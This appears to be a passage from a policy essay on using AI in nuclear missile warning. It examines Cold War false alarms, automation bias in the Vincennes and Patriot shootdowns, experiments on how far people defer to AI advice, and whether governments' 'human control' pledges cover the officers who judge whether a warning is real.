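Let r be the share of false alarms that people correctly reject, and w the chance that accepting one leads to nuclear war. Out of many false alarms, a share r are rejected. A further share (1 − r)(1 − w) are accepted but cause no war, because a later safeguard works. Historians can study only these two groups, so the success rate they observe is:

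observed success rate = r / (r + (1 − r)(1 − w))

These results use invented values. The last column uses the 1 in 2,500 chance from the earlier example in which Soviet practice required more than a satellite alarm.

| True success rate | Observed rate if acceptance always means war | If it means war half the time | If it means war 1 time in 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 67% | 50% |

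If accepting a false alarm always caused a war, the surviving record would show people catching every false alarm, even if they had caught only half. If later safeguards nearly always prevented war, the failures would be recorded too, and the record would be almost accurate. So anyone who believes the world repeatedly came within one decision of war cannot use the record to show that human doubt is reliable. That argument is open only to someone who trusts the later safeguards, which would mean that each act of doubt mattered less.

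People did not always doubt false alarms. Brzezinski apparently believed one for several minutes, and one of about thirty Soviet command centres obeyed a false alert in the 1970s. Neither case ended in disaster, which suggests that accepting an alarm was not always enough to cause one, at least at those points in the chain.

Secrecy also distorts the record of false alarms. The public did not learn of the 28 May 1980 alarm until Brown's memo was released decades later. Officials have more reason to conceal badly handled alarms than well-handled ones, but many well-handled alarms are also missing from the record, because a fault that officers dismissed in ten seconds left little to file.

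Even without these problems, the difficult cases are too few to support much confidence. If officers had only a 47 per cent chance of rejecting each of the alarms that led to the four threat assessment conferences, they would have rejected all four about one time in twenty. Most of the 147 lesser alarms were easy, and success with easy alarms is little evidence of how officers would respond to a realistic simulation of war.

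The record also includes no real attacks, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the same people would have missed one. Senators Hart and Goldwater raised this concern after noticing "an air of confusion" in the command posts on 3 June. Officers had quickly recognised that the data were false, but the senators wondered whether they could have handled a real attack that began while they were still looking for the source of the error.

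### Luck or a working system

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked in June 1980, because people correctly judged the electronics' errors. Brown had told Carter much the same in November, and argued that the system corrected errors before they could compound. In the State Department memo *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) compared the computer to a burglar alarm, because it alerts people but takes no part in the decision to retaliate.

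Much supports this reading. Engineers had given the command posts a direct line to some of the sensors to expose false data, and it did. Commanders could also reverse the early responses. Starting a bomber's engines does little harm and protects the bomber if the attack is real, so it is reasonable even on evidence far too weak to justify a launch. No bomber even taxied on 3 or 6 June, and at the time of the Senate report nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

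The timing of the November 1979 false alarm was arguably lucky. Wright notes that relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm then, which made officers sceptical from the start. In a book that the National Security Archive summarises, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same alarm during a crisis might have led more nervous officials to launch bombers or worse. He also thinks defence officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the system badly.

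The repairs partly support his criticism. Brown assured Carter in November 1979 that new rules for the test computer had eliminated the chance of a repeat. He was right about that fault, but within seven months a different one had put thousands of missiles on the screens. Brown then called the situation "very serious" and warned that an unrelated malfunction might cause another false alert. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) found that the warning system still used incompatible computers and that its central command post was still waiting for an uninterruptible power supply.

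Only some of the safeguards depended on circumstances. Khrushchev's visit to New York in 1960 was pure chance, but the satellites that reported no launches in November 1979 would have reported none during a crisis either. A crisis would have changed how long people were willing to wait for that evidence and how much they trusted it. They would not have had to wait long, however, since the first doubts arose within a minute.

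Sagan's other example, in which a false alarm coincides with a real Soviet missile test, is harder to answer. Tests were common enough that duty officers regularly dismissed them in their conferences, so the combination was plausible. The satellites would then have detected rocket exhaust over the Soviet Union while NORAD's screen showed a massive attack. Careful officers could still have noticed that a few test launches did not look like 1,400 missiles, but they would have had to compare numbers and locations under pressure instead of simply seeing that the sensors had detected nothing.

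## Whether people doubt a machine that is usually right

The fifth step of the argument about AI is that people will doubt an AI warning less than Petrov doubted Oko, because the AI will usually be right. The Cold War's false alarms aren't a direct test of this, because Petrov was judging a new and faulty system, and American officers met to consider a possible threat every few days. The best evidence comes from two weapon systems involved in shooting down the wrong aircraft, and from experiments in which people took advice from a machine.

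### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and calibrated trust

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe two forms in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. People make an error of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. In missile warning, accepting a false alarm would be an error of commission, and overlooking a real attack because the screen stayed blank would be an error of omission.

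Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's output that should have been accepted. Someone with calibrated trust avoids both faults by trusting the machine according to how often it is right in the current conditions. Oko, for example, might have deserved trust for most of the year but very little during the hours when the sun lined up with Montana.

To demonstrate automation bias, a researcher has to show that the operator had evidence against the machine and gave it too little weight, or could easily have looked for such evidence and didn't. A single mistake isn't enough. If a machine is right nine times in ten and its operator has no other evidence, the operator should follow it every time, and will be wrong one time in ten through no fault of judgement.

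### What people learn from a machine's record

Whether a warning system is "usually right" depends on whether we count every hour it runs or only the alarms it gives. A system that gives one false alarm in ten years and is otherwise correctly silent is right in more than 99.99 per cent of hours, but its only alarm was false. How far an officer trusts the next alarm will depend partly on which of these records he has in mind.

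Frequent false alarms teach officers to doubt the system. If the siren sounds every week and no missile ever arrives, investigating takes effort and ignoring the siren seems harmless. Some of this disbelief is justified, since most alarms from such a system are false, but it becomes algorithm aversion when officers stop looking for signs that an alarm is real. Even one error can damage trust. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite research in which people distrusted a system more after it had failed, even if it was normally highly reliable.

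Operators learn to trust a machine that is consistently accurate. Checking it takes effort and nearly always confirms what it reported, so they check less often and get less practice at noticing errors. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe a similar problem in aviation. Automation has made flying much safer, but pilots now seldom have to take over in a complicated situation, so they may do it worse when they must.

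A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), supports this explanation. It found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Uneven performance seems to keep people alert. However, the finding is about how people respond when the machine is wrong, and a more accurate machine is wrong less often.

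People can also defer to a machine when they aren't under time pressure. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Those responsible had years to reconsider and substantial evidence of errors, but they found it easier to believe that hundreds of branch managers were stealing than that the software was wrong. The accounting system wasn't AI, but the case suggests that more time won't necessarily lead people to doubt a machine.

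Officers could also come to trust an AI warning system because it handles easy cases well. If they had watched it correctly classify hundreds of test flights and satellite launches, they would have good reason to trust it with ordinary launches, but not when the sun was in a rare alignment or a simulated attack appeared on a live screen.

### The airliner and the USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines long-range radar, computers and missiles. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported from leaked findings that sailors had misread the radar data under the pressure of combat. Many people had suspected that the new system itself had mistaken the Airbus for a fighter.

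The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate.

The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that Iran's military also used. A sailor picked up a military identification code, most likely from a fighter on the ground, but thought it came from the airliner, which he reported as an F-14. Another sailor checked the airline timetable but missed the flight. In *The Fog of War*, a Navy history of the incident, Cox (2018) attributes this partly to the dark control room, a time difference between the two airports and the late departure.

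Aegis also detected the airliner's civilian code. The officer in charge of air defence discounted it because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both civilian and military codes. This was reasonable, but it meant the civilian code was now only weak evidence against the theory that the aircraft was a fighter.

The ship's radar correctly showed the airliner climbing. But in the last half-minute before Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, a crew member reported that it was losing altitude. Rogers had known about the possible threat for less than five minutes.

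The investigators could not explain how the crew got the altitude wrong. Cox traces the error to a reused tracking number. Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474. It then switched the airliner to 4131, the number another ship had given it, and reused 4474 for an American jet descending towards a carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he received a correct answer about the American jet instead of the airliner.

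Writers have used the incident to support opposite conclusions. An article from the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, says that Aegis wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted it too much to object. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew failed to take this in. Crowe's review fits neither version. He wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people still had to make that judgement.

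Crowe had reasons to protect the Navy, and he told the press that the *Vincennes* had been in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong. But his account of what Aegis was built to do is more specific than the other two accounts, and Cox agrees in his history that the radar data were right.

The crew therefore acted against correct data, though "algorithm aversion" only partly describes what happened. The term fits best where an officer considered the civilian code, which was accurate, and discounted it. The altitude error looks more like a misunderstanding, made worse by software that reused a number during a battle.

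In the same incident, Commander David Carlson of another ship, the frigate USS *Sides*, deferred to the machine. He had good reasons for judging that the aircraft was an airliner: it was climbing steadily, gave off none of the signals expected of an F-14, and didn't react when he pointed his missile radar at it. But he told nobody on the *Vincennes*, because he assumed that its more advanced Aegis system gave its crew a better picture than his own. Petrov's doubt was useful because, unlike Carlson, he reported it.

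The incident complicates the idea that people serve as a check on machines, because people produced this false alarm even though the machine's data included some of the best evidence against it. Crowe recommended a display that would show the captain directly whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Such a display would at least have given someone a reason to object, but it might not have saved the airliner. Crowe thought the altitude report alone was unlikely to have settled the decision, given how little time was left.

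### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Patriot does much the same job on land as Aegis does at sea. Its radar tracks incoming aircraft and missiles, its computer classifies them, and it can fire with or without a person's approval, depending on how it is set.

The news site Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches, of which two, or nearly one in five, hit allied aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that in the first 30 days of the war, Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks that they might have been expected to counter, while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, nearly all friendly. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, although many of those aircraft never flew near a Patriot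 battery. As in missile warning, real targets were so rare that the system could be right about almost every aircraft and still be wrong in a large share of its launches.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita blame the way the Army taught crews to use Patriot. Official guidance made automatic engagement the default because ballistic missiles left very little time to decide. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and Patriot had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. Crews became used to "trusting the system without question", in the words of one analysis that Kahn and colleagues quote. In some of the incidents, a person had to approve the shot and did so based on a wrong identification.

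Human approval therefore added little protection. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, wrote that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. In a 2017 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), he attributed the shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures. The Army had already introduced safety measures meant to put people firmly in control when Patriot hit the F-18, so the measures didn't quickly undo habits that crews had learned over years.

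Navy training for Aegis, by contrast, warned crews that equipment might malfunction and stressed their responsibility. Organisations with opposite attitudes to automation thus made opposite errors with similar systems. The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on one Navy accident and a handful of Patriot accidents, in different wars 15 years apart.

Jeffrey Ding offers a rival explanation for the *Vincennes* and 2003 Patriot shootdowns in *Machine Failing* (2024). He argues that such accidents come from flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software, including poor contact between programmers and users. He describes an earlier accident in which a Patriot computer had run for so long that it lost precision in tracking incoming missiles. Specialists had already written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer that long without a restart.

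More sceptical operators would have been little help in that case, because they could see no sign that the tracking was off. In 2003, trust and design probably both mattered. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised Patriot's operating philosophy and procedures as well as its displays and software. Crews had learned not to question the system, and its displays showed too little information for them to check it.

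### An experiment modelled on Petrov's position

In an experiment for an undergraduate thesis on AI in nuclear command, 113 people took a role somewhat like Petrov's. Each read about five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. For each one, they saw 25 warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

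One group worked from the indicators alone. The other two also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI trained on military data. The researcher had written or altered these assessments to suit the experiment. The AI was right in all four practice crises for one of these groups, but for the other it was wrong once, giving an absurdly high estimate for a low-risk crisis.

In the fifth crisis the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a first strike. The results were:

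| What people had seen before the fifth crisis | Share who launched |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| An AI that had always been right | 31.4% |
| An AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

People who had seen only correct advice were more than three times as likely to launch. They also raised their own estimates of the danger, so the advice affected their beliefs as well as their decisions. A single failure during practice brought launches back to about the level of the group without AI.

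Four correct answers are very little evidence that a machine is reliable, since one that was right half the time would get four in a row right one time in sixteen. The AI also had no sensor and assessed the same 25 indicators that participants could read, so automation bias is a plausible explanation. But the thesis counts every launch above the rate in the group without AI as bias, and some participants may have reasonably concluded that a program with a perfect score was better than they were at weighing 25 indicators in under two minutes.

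The result for the AI that had failed once is encouraging, but it has two possible explanations. Those participants may have gone back to reading the evidence, which would be calibrated trust, or they may have stopped trusting the AI altogether, which would be algorithm aversion. The final crisis can't distinguish them because its warning was false, so someone who rejected everything the AI produced would have done just as well. A test with a true warning and indicators too ambiguous to settle the matter would have shown the difference.

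The groups were also small. If the percentages cover all 113 people, the only numbers that fit are 3 launches among 34 people without AI, 11 among 35 with the always-right AI, and 4 among 44 with the AI that failed once. The main comparison, between the always-right AI and no AI, rests on only 14 launches. About two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so the effect may not be specific to machines; people might have deferred just as much to a trusted colleague.

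### Identifying aircraft with advice from an AI

Horowitz and Kahn ran a far larger study, with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a second opinion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

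People's background in AI affected how often they changed their answers after AI advice. The study scored background by combining people's knowledge of AI, their experience with it and how much they had heard about it. The predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent at the lowest score, 25 per cent at a middle score and 16 per cent at the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI among people who know nothing about it, bias towards it among those who know a little, and better calibration among those who know a lot.

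Switching rates alone can't support all of that. The most knowledgeable people switched even less than the least knowledgeable, yet their low rate is treated as good calibration, while low switching among the least knowledgeable is treated as aversion. To tell the two apart, we need to know whether people switched at the right times, and some evidence suggests that the more knowledgeable did. Among people who had done badly in practice, the accuracy of decisions about whether to take the AI's advice rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

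The task was also hard for most participants. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Someone who is close to guessing has good reason to accept a second opinion. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for people who got none right.

The study's main limitation for the question of AI warning systems is that the advice was right or wrong at random. Nobody in it worked with a machine that was usually right, so it cannot show how a long record of accuracy affects doubt. It does show that deference varies with what people know about the technology and how well they can do the task themselves, and Petrov would have scored highly on both.

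Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same aircraft-identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the results were:

| | Cadets | Public |
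|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, counting only rounds where the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is the most useful because people can follow wrong advice only when they receive it. Its figures also allow for differences in age, sex, attitudes to AI, background in AI and practice scores. On this measure, cadets followed the AI's wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

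Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested an adviser was. Whether the adviser was human or AI, they changed their answers nearly twice as often when it was described as extensively tested rather than still in training. The young members of the public made almost no distinction. The cadets' behavior is closer to calibrated trust than a general suspicion of machines would be.

The paper treats the third row as evidence that algorithm aversion was equally common in both groups, but there is reason to doubt this. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, about 519 easy rounds should have included AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The paper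 acknowledges that its measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The cadets' training at West Point, which covers AI and decisions in combat, is a plausible reason they were better at resisting wrong advice, but the study can't establish this. They were also much better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this difference, though five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets were also volunteers, and they took the test three years later than the public, after AI chatbots had become familiar.

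### Fewer false alarms, but less doubt about each one

A more accurate machine gives people fewer false alarms to judge, but they may believe a larger share of those that remain. The harm depends on both:

harmful responses = number of false alarms × share that people believe

In a rough illustration using the thesis's figures, people believe 9.1 per cent of false alarms from a system they have seen fail and 31.4 per cent of those from a system that has always been right. The second share is about 3.5 times the first, so the trusted system would do less harm only if it reduced false alarms by more than a factor of about 3.5.

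| | False alarms | Share believed | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusted system | 1,000 | 9.1% | 91 |
| Trusted system, half as many false alarms | 500 | 31.4% | 157 |
| Trusted system, about 3.5 times fewer | 290 | 31.4% | 91 |
| Trusted system, ten times fewer | 100 | 31.4% | 31 |

In this example, halving the number of false alarms raises the number of harmful responses from 91 to 157. Cutting false alarms tenfold greatly reduces harmful responses, even though people believe each remaining alarm more readily. Critics and defenders of AI can therefore both be right about human behaviour and still disagree about the outcome, because greater trust can cancel out a modest improvement but not a large enough one.

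Trust can do only limited damage, because at worst people believe every false alarm. If they now believe 9.1 per cent, an elevenfold cut in false alarms is enough to keep the number believed from rising, even in that case. But the better people already are at rejecting false alarms, the more a new system may have to improve. If officers now accept one false alarm in 1,000 and would accept one in ten from a machine they trusted, false alarms would have to fall a hundredfold to keep the number accepted from rising. American officers dismissed all 147 possible threats in 1979 and 1980, which suggests that a professional warning centre may start from a very low rate of acceptance.

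The kind of false alarm matters as well as the number. Software that learns to recognise sunlight on clouds would remove alarms that experienced officers might have rejected anyway. The remaining alarms could be the most convincing, such as a complete simulated attack. People would then believe a larger share of false alarms, even if their trust in the machine had not changed.

The formula also leaves out real attacks. People who distrust a system are more likely to dismiss its warning of one. That mistake would do the most harm under a launch-on-warning policy, because the state could lose its missiles before firing them.

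### Why the thesis figures don't describe a real command

The figure of 3.5 is very uncertain because there were so few launches. A standard approximation based on the likely group sizes gives a 95 per cent interval from about 1.2 to 10. If the true figure is 1.2, halving the false alarms would be enough to reduce the harm, but if it is 10, they would have to fall by more than a factor of ten.

The decision was also different from the one Petrov faced. Participants in the thesis study had to choose whether to start a nuclear war over an attack that might be coming, and they could launch alone, with no colleagues to consult and no real consequences. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether a report of missiles already in flight was credible, and there were several later checks before a launch.

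These differences could raise or lower the launch rate. Senior officers might take far more care than survey participants and be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But they would also face more stress and more complicated evidence, and they might have worked with the machine for years instead of four practice rounds. If four correct answers can raise the launch rate to 31.4 per cent, several years of them could raise it further, but nobody has measured this.

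The share of alarms that people believe probably varies too. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports on a workshop in which military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers played through a simulated nuclear crisis. Participants tended to trust the AI when it supported what they already thought and dismiss it when it didn't. The workshop produced observations rather than measurements, but the pattern is worrying for missile warning. Leaders who feared an attack might accept an AI's false alarm and reject an all-clear, so its accuracy in calm periods would be a poor predictor of how they would use it in a crisis.

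Greater trust may change other behaviour too. War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* cites research on car safety in which people took more risks with technology they believed was safe. A military that trusted its warning system might cut back on separate checks, or plan to launch sooner after an alarm. A false alarm would then be more dangerous, even if officers doubted it as much as before.

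Training could weaken the trade-off by lowering the share of false alarms that people believe without making the machine less accurate. The thesis suggests showing operators a serious failure during exercises, and the cadets' results suggest that people can learn to judge an adviser by how well it has been tested. The exercises would need true warnings as well as false ones, because an officer who had practised only on the machine's failures might learn to reject all its warnings, and nobody would find out until a real attack.

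## What AI does in missile warning today, and what human control covers

Trust in machines matters for missile warning only if states use AI where it shapes what people believe about an attack, as the argument's fourth step assumes they will. Governments keep most of the evidence secret, and writers use "AI" for very different kinds of software. Saltini (2023), in *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications*, notes that nuclear-armed states already have techniques that fall under the term in their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 means the people, procedures and equipment through which a state detects attacks, decides on nuclear use and sends orders. Saltini adds that the newest kind of AI would bring larger and different problems.

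### Written rules and learned ones

Older automation, such as the American satellites' brightness threshold, follows rules that engineers wrote. An engineer could explain exactly why it reported a launch.

In machine learning, engineers give a program many labelled examples, such as recordings of missiles and of sunlit clouds. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The engineers don't write the rule it ends up using, and often nobody can state it afterwards.

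Automation in American warning systems dates back to the 1950s, according to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists. Computers in the SAGE air defence network tracked bombers from radar data, and the first missile-warning radars filtered clutter from their echoes. By the 1970s, satellites were matching infrared signals to the expected pattern of a missile's exhaust. *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (Rautenbach, 2022) likewise distinguishes this earlier automation and basic AI from modern machine learning.

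By the loosest definition, Petrov was already working with AI in 1983. Software with written rules and software with learned rules can both fail in conditions their makers did not foresee, as Oko did with sunlight. But engineers can usually correct an error in a written rule. To correct a learned rule, they may have to retrain the program and test it again, without being sure what else has changed.

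### What the United States has, and what it wants

Agahi (2026) describes American warning systems as semi-automated in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Software detects and tracks possible launches, and human operators interpret the results, a division of labour much like the one at Serpukhov-15.

The publicly known machine-learning projects are at earlier stages. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Hays reports that the military is also exploring AI that combines sensor data and separates real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight, which caused the false alarms of October 1979 and September 1983 respectively.

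In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, announced plans for software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data. Agahi writes that the software is meant to find connections human analysts might miss. The announcement suggests that the office did not yet have a finished tool, though other parts of the military might have had one in secret.

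Senior officers want to use more AI. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and that it needed data scientists to do so. According to Hays, the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command, control and communications.

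The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, argues that AI is already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise through intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. It names no missile-warning system that uses AI, and many of its examples come from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran.

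Its point about intelligence still matters. An AI that never handles satellite data could change how leaders read a warning by persuading them that an attack is likely. In the earlier example with the more accurate warning system, assuming that an attack was ten times more likely before the alarm raised the chance that a five-missile alarm was real from 28 to 79 per cent. A mistaken intelligence assessment could therefore do as much damage as a sensor error.

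### Russia and China

Less is known about Russia. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) quotes a December 2024 interview with Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, who commanded the Strategic Rocket Forces. He called it "currently impractical" to replace a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons. He added that the AI his forces were introducing had not been fully worked out even for some routine operations.

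Karakaev's forces operate land-based missiles, so his remarks reveal little about the software behind Russia's warning satellites and radars. The word "currently" also leaves open a later change. The accuracy of the warning data matters to Russian policy because the country's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, refers to receiving data on ballistic missile launches.

China is thought to be fielding a network of satellites and radars, including over-the-horizon radars, that sends its data to joint command posts. American officials suspect that China is moving towards launch on warning. Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's rocket force, has said that the country could retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons landed.

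As of October 2025, Su and colleagues wrote, AI had not yet been directly associated with these efforts, though a new warning network built in the 2020s may well use machine learning. They also cite Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist who worries that people might doubt an opaque system's decisions in an emergency. His concern is the opposite of the one in the argument's fifth step, which is that people will doubt the system too little.

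### Six tasks for AI

"AI in missile warning" could mean any of several tasks. The table gives the public state of each, mostly from American sources.

| Task | How it works without machine learning | What machine learning might add | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting launches | Software applies brightness thresholds and looks for known exhaust patterns | Closer comparison with recordings of past launches | Proposed |
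| Combining sensor data | Officers compare satellite and radar reports | One picture drawn from many sources | Plans announced in September 2026 |
| Filtering false detections | Software applies written rules about brightness and movement | Learned differences between missiles, debris and sunlight | In development in 2024 |
| Predicting attacks | Intelligence analysts look for preparations | Patterns across large amounts of data | A hope of some officials and analysts |
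| Summarising for leaders | Officers brief them | Automatic selection and wording of the main points | Suggested by analysts |
| Recommending responses | Advisers present prepared options | Ranked options and simulated enemy reactions | Suggested by analysts and former officials |

AI is most promising for detecting launches and filtering out false detections, because engineers can test the results. Armed forces have recorded many missile tests and space launches, along with huge amounts of cloud, snow and sunlight. If a program mistakes one for the other, testing it on recordings it has not seen before may reveal the error.

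Predicting a nuclear attack is much harder, because there are no examples of the kind of attack these systems watch for. Su and colleagues note that even nuclear crises are too few to train a prediction program well. Engineers could train one on war games or other kinds of conflict, but they would have no good way to check whether its predictions held for a real attack. The KGB's Operation RYaN produced inflated reports without using machine learning.

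A program can also identify a launch correctly without settling the most important question, whether the launch is a threat, as Russia's radars did with the Norwegian research rocket in 1995. Agahi points out that this judgment requires political and military context that an AI may lack.

Even summarising carries risk, because a summary determines which evidence a leader hears. A summary that reports "high confidence of attack" but omits that the radars have detected nothing leaves out the best reason for doubt. Hays rates the automatic sorting of information in command centres as a medium risk for this kind of reason.

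He classes routine sensor monitoring and anomaly flagging as low-risk. That rating seems too low for missile warning, where a faulty sensor may be the only cause of an alarm. Agahi suggests using AI to recognise such faults. If the AI wrongly flagged a working satellite as broken, officers might dismiss a real attack.

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 interview, the former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi suggests that AI could show a president which targets no longer matter or have already been destroyed. Such advice would mostly come after the president had accepted that an attack was real, so it bears less on false alarms. But a list of strike options that arrived with an unconfirmed warning could make the warning seem more certain than it was.

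On the public evidence, the fourth step of the argument is a reasonable forecast. The United States is working on filtering and combining warning data, which shapes what people believe about an attack. There is no comparable public evidence for Russia or China.

### What governments have promised

Official promises about AI and nuclear weapons mostly refer to a "human in the loop" or "human control", but their wording differs in ways that matter for missile warning.

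| Commitment | Key words | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| France, Britain and the United States, July 2022 | Human control of actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" | Joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" | Policy statement, repeated by Cotton in March 2025 |
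| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Shared political statement, not a treaty |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025, section 1638 | AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" | Statement of policy in law |

The American review applied its promise "in all cases" and defined the president's decisions as those "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". For missile warning, the most important word in the promise is "informing". A president can't decide how to respond to an attack without being told that one is under way, so on a natural reading the promise also covers the people who judge whether a warning is true.

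Chris McGuire, one of the officials behind the sentence, describes it more narrowly. He told ChinaTalk that he proposed such a commitment while at the White House in mid-2021, and that Defense Department staff found it odd because nobody was planning to let AI decide on nuclear use. He thinks AI should be used throughout NC3, including early warning, and that the restriction applies to the decision to use nuclear weapons. His view is not proof of what the published sentence means, but it is evidence that its supporters may disagree about whether it applies to a duty officer.

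The Biden–Xi statement omits the word "informing". Vaddi calls it "a much simpler, less expansive statement" and says he wouldn't call it an agreement, although both governments published the same sentence. Getting China to say anything on the subject was an achievement, but the statement would allow a machine to judge every warning as long as a person decided whether to launch.

The American law names three safeguards that AI should not weaken: the working of the weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and the requirement that people act before a presidential order takes effect. All three concern weapons or orders, and none clearly covers a warning on its way to the president. The law also uses "should", which is weaker than a ban. In 2023 members of Congress introduced a bill to prohibit spending on the launch of nuclear weapons by autonomous systems, but that bill also concerned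 launches rather than warnings.

Other governments have endorsed the general principle. France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States were among those that backed a 2024 document from a summit on military AI calling for "human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions. The United States dropped similar language from a separate 2023 declaration because officials from non-nuclear states objected. According to Su and colleagues, these officials feared that insisting on human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

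### The United Nations in autumn 2026

The UN debates of autumn 2026 did little to clarify these promises. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement to keep talking but no firm commitment, after opposition from the United States and Russia. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 states have supported a General Assembly resolution on such weapons. Both the talks and the resolution concern weapons that select and attack targets, rather than warning systems that tell people what is happening.

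Also in November, a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 to adopt a Russian resolution on governing AI. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports that the resolution excludes military uses. The full Assembly still had to vote on it in December.

The main conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where nuclear and non-nuclear states might have agreed on common wording, ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). A separate General Assembly resolution addresses AI in nuclear command. Such resolutions carry political weight but do not bind nuclear-armed states.

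### The job the promises may not cover

Petrov's job was to judge whether a report was true, and he had no say over whether the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons. Under the Biden–Xi wording, a government could replace him with a program and send the program's conclusion to the president without breaking its promise.

The American wording gives his job more protection if validating a warning counts as an action "critical to informing" the president, which it very likely does. But Su and colleagues observe that states have not specified which actions must be left to humans. Even on a generous reading, the wording requires only that a person take part, and doesn't specify what that person must be able to see.

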